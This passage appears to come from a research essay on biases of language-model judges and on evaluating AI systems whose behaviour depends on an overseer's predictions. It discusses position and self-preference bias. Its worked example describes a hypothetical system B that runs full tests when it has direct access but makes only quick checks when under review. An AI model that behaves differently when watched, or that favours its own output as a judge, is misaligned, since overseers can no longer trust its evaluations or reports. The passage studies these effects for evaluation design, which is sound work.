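Many evaluations now use a language model as the judge, and researchers have measured what such judges do when they have little reason to prefer one answer. One simple check is to show the judge the same two answers in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% with Llama3-8B.

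In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 of 29, which could be chance. These are small or older models, so their error rates may not apply to the best current judges. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that order matters most when the answers are close in quality. In those cases, the judge's preference for one position can determine which answer it picks.

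The effect can also depend on what the answers look like. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave several judges pairs of identical plain answers, and they declared a tie every time. Order affected their verdicts only when one answer contained what looked like citations. Grading answers one at a time doesn't remove order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric listed the possible scores influenced six judges.

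Grading one answer at a time can also create ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs tied and two or more answers almost always shared the top score. Picking the top-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

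Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare the answers in 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs, which raised both shares. But even among pairs that had tied on score although the reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner when it compared them directly, and it was right 78.5% of the time. Many of the ties therefore came from how Landesberg had first asked for a judgement.

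A tie on one measure can also hide a large difference on another. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round with six models and 11 tasks. Epoch graded the work against the standard it sets for its employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 65%.

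*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An overseer that relied on the index could pick either model, and its choice would make a large difference to the work. Whichever it picked, the model would not be ready to take over any of the tasks.

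Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Results from other studies differ on how general this preference is. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 disfavoured it and 3 showed no clear bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding names is a weak safeguard.

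Some of the judges' apparent preference for their own answers reflects uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared this preference with a baseline from models of similar ability, which reduced the measured preference by an average of 98.76% on a set of mathematics problems. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, however, most judges still significantly preferred their own answers.

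### Bias between equals and several correct predictions

A judge comparing two equal answers may favour the first, and an overseer may be able to correctly expect either behaviour from system B. In both cases, the stated aim doesn't determine the choice. The judge's verdict doesn't change the answers, so a developer can show them in both orders and average the results, which cancels a simple preference for one position. But the overseer's prediction changes what B does, so even an unbiased overseer could correctly predict full tests or quick checks. Averaging B's scores under the two predictions gives 73.5, which B wouldn't earn under either one.

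*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) usefully separates three kinds of judge behaviour: picking the same position in both orders, declaring a tie in only one order, and declaring a tie in both. The first two show that the order influenced the verdict, while the third is a stable tie.

A question can have more than one correct answer even without any feedback. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study ratings such as whether a comment is toxic, where a careful rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. They separate three reasons ratings vary: people interpret the item differently, they make mistakes, and the form allows only one answer when they would accept several.

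Suppose that human raters and a model judge all consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable answers for a set of comments. When forced to choose, the humans say "no" 90% of the time and the judge says "yes" 90% of the time. If they choose independently, they agree on only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of ratings, even though they hold the same view of every comment. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters for every answer they find reasonable. In a test with five commercial models rating toxicity, the judge selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by their approach.

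When a system responds to its overseer, evaluators can check whether more than one prediction can be right by having the overseer act on each possible prediction and seeing which ones come true. If two do, removing the overseer's biases won't produce a single correct score.

### A procedure for finding reversals

The results above suggest a way to test whether a ranking depends on the overseer's choice, but none of the studies tests the whole procedure.

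1. State what the overseer predicts, in which situation, and what it does after each prediction.
2. For each policy, list the overseer's admissible responses, meaning those compatible with correct prediction and with any other aim it has.
3. Run the policy under each response and record its best and worst scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with responses that fall slightly short of the overseer's aim.
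5. Report each pair of policies whose ranking changes, and the responses that change it.

For the two bug-fixing systems, the first step may be enough. If the overseer asks what a system would do with direct access, the only correct answer for either system is "full tests", and B wins by 87 to 85. But an overseer that wrongly gave the other answer for B would put it under review and never see the mistake. If the overseer asks what the system will do that day, A has one admissible response and B has two. In step 3, A then scores 85 in every case, while B scores 87 at best and 60 at worst.

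The fourth step matters because real systems are not perfectly consistent. Suppose B also runs the full tests on 5% of the days when it is under review. Predicting quick checks is then right on 95% of reviewed days, while predicting full tests is right every time B has direct access. The two predictions are no longer equally accurate, so an overseer that always makes the most accurate prediction gives B direct access. On reviewed days, B averages 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 40 = 59 fixes.

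| Predictions the overseer might make | A | B at best | B at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most accurate | 85 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Any within 10 percentage points of the most accurate | 85 | 86.9 | 59 |

Gan, Han and colleagues test against followers' near-best replies, and this test applies the same idea to accuracy. The developer should report that B leads by 1.9 fixes a day if the overseer expects full tests and trails by 26 if it expects quick checks. Which policy to choose then depends on the company's criterion. If it maximises expected value, it should pick B only if it is at least 93% sure that the overseer will expect full tests.

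The procedure requires many test runs. An overseer that makes ten separate two-way choices has up to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations of responses, and a developer has to run each policy under all of them or search for the ones that produce the best and worst scores. Measuring an accuracy of 95% to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 independent trials. Developers also have to try treatments that the overseer might never choose, and they can still leave out an important one. If they include responses that no real overseer would make, the worst score will make a good system look bad.

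Exact ties can matter even if real overseers are noisy, at least where scores are coarse. In Landesberg's results, GPT-5 gave the same score to most pairs. B's problem can also arise without an exact tie. Suppose the overseer expects the system to do what it did on the previous ordinary day, but misreads the record 1% of the time. Once B is under review, it makes quick checks, so the overseer keeps B under review until the next misreading, which takes 100 ordinary days on average.

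Over several years, B would get direct access on about half of its ordinary days and average 73.5 fixes a day, while A would average about 85. But in a test lasting 20 ordinary days, B would usually get only one treatment. If the test started with direct access, B would probably average more fixes than A.

The direction of the noise can matter more than its size. If the overseer misread full tests as quick checks only 0.1% of the time, and quick checks as full tests 10% of the time, B would have direct access on about 99% of ordinary days, average about 86.7 fixes, and beat A in the long run.

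The objection is stronger if the overseer's guess each day doesn't depend on what the system did before. The company could then learn from a few months of testing how often each system gets direct access, and rank the two by their averages. It would have little reason to plan for the worst case unless it expected to change overseers.
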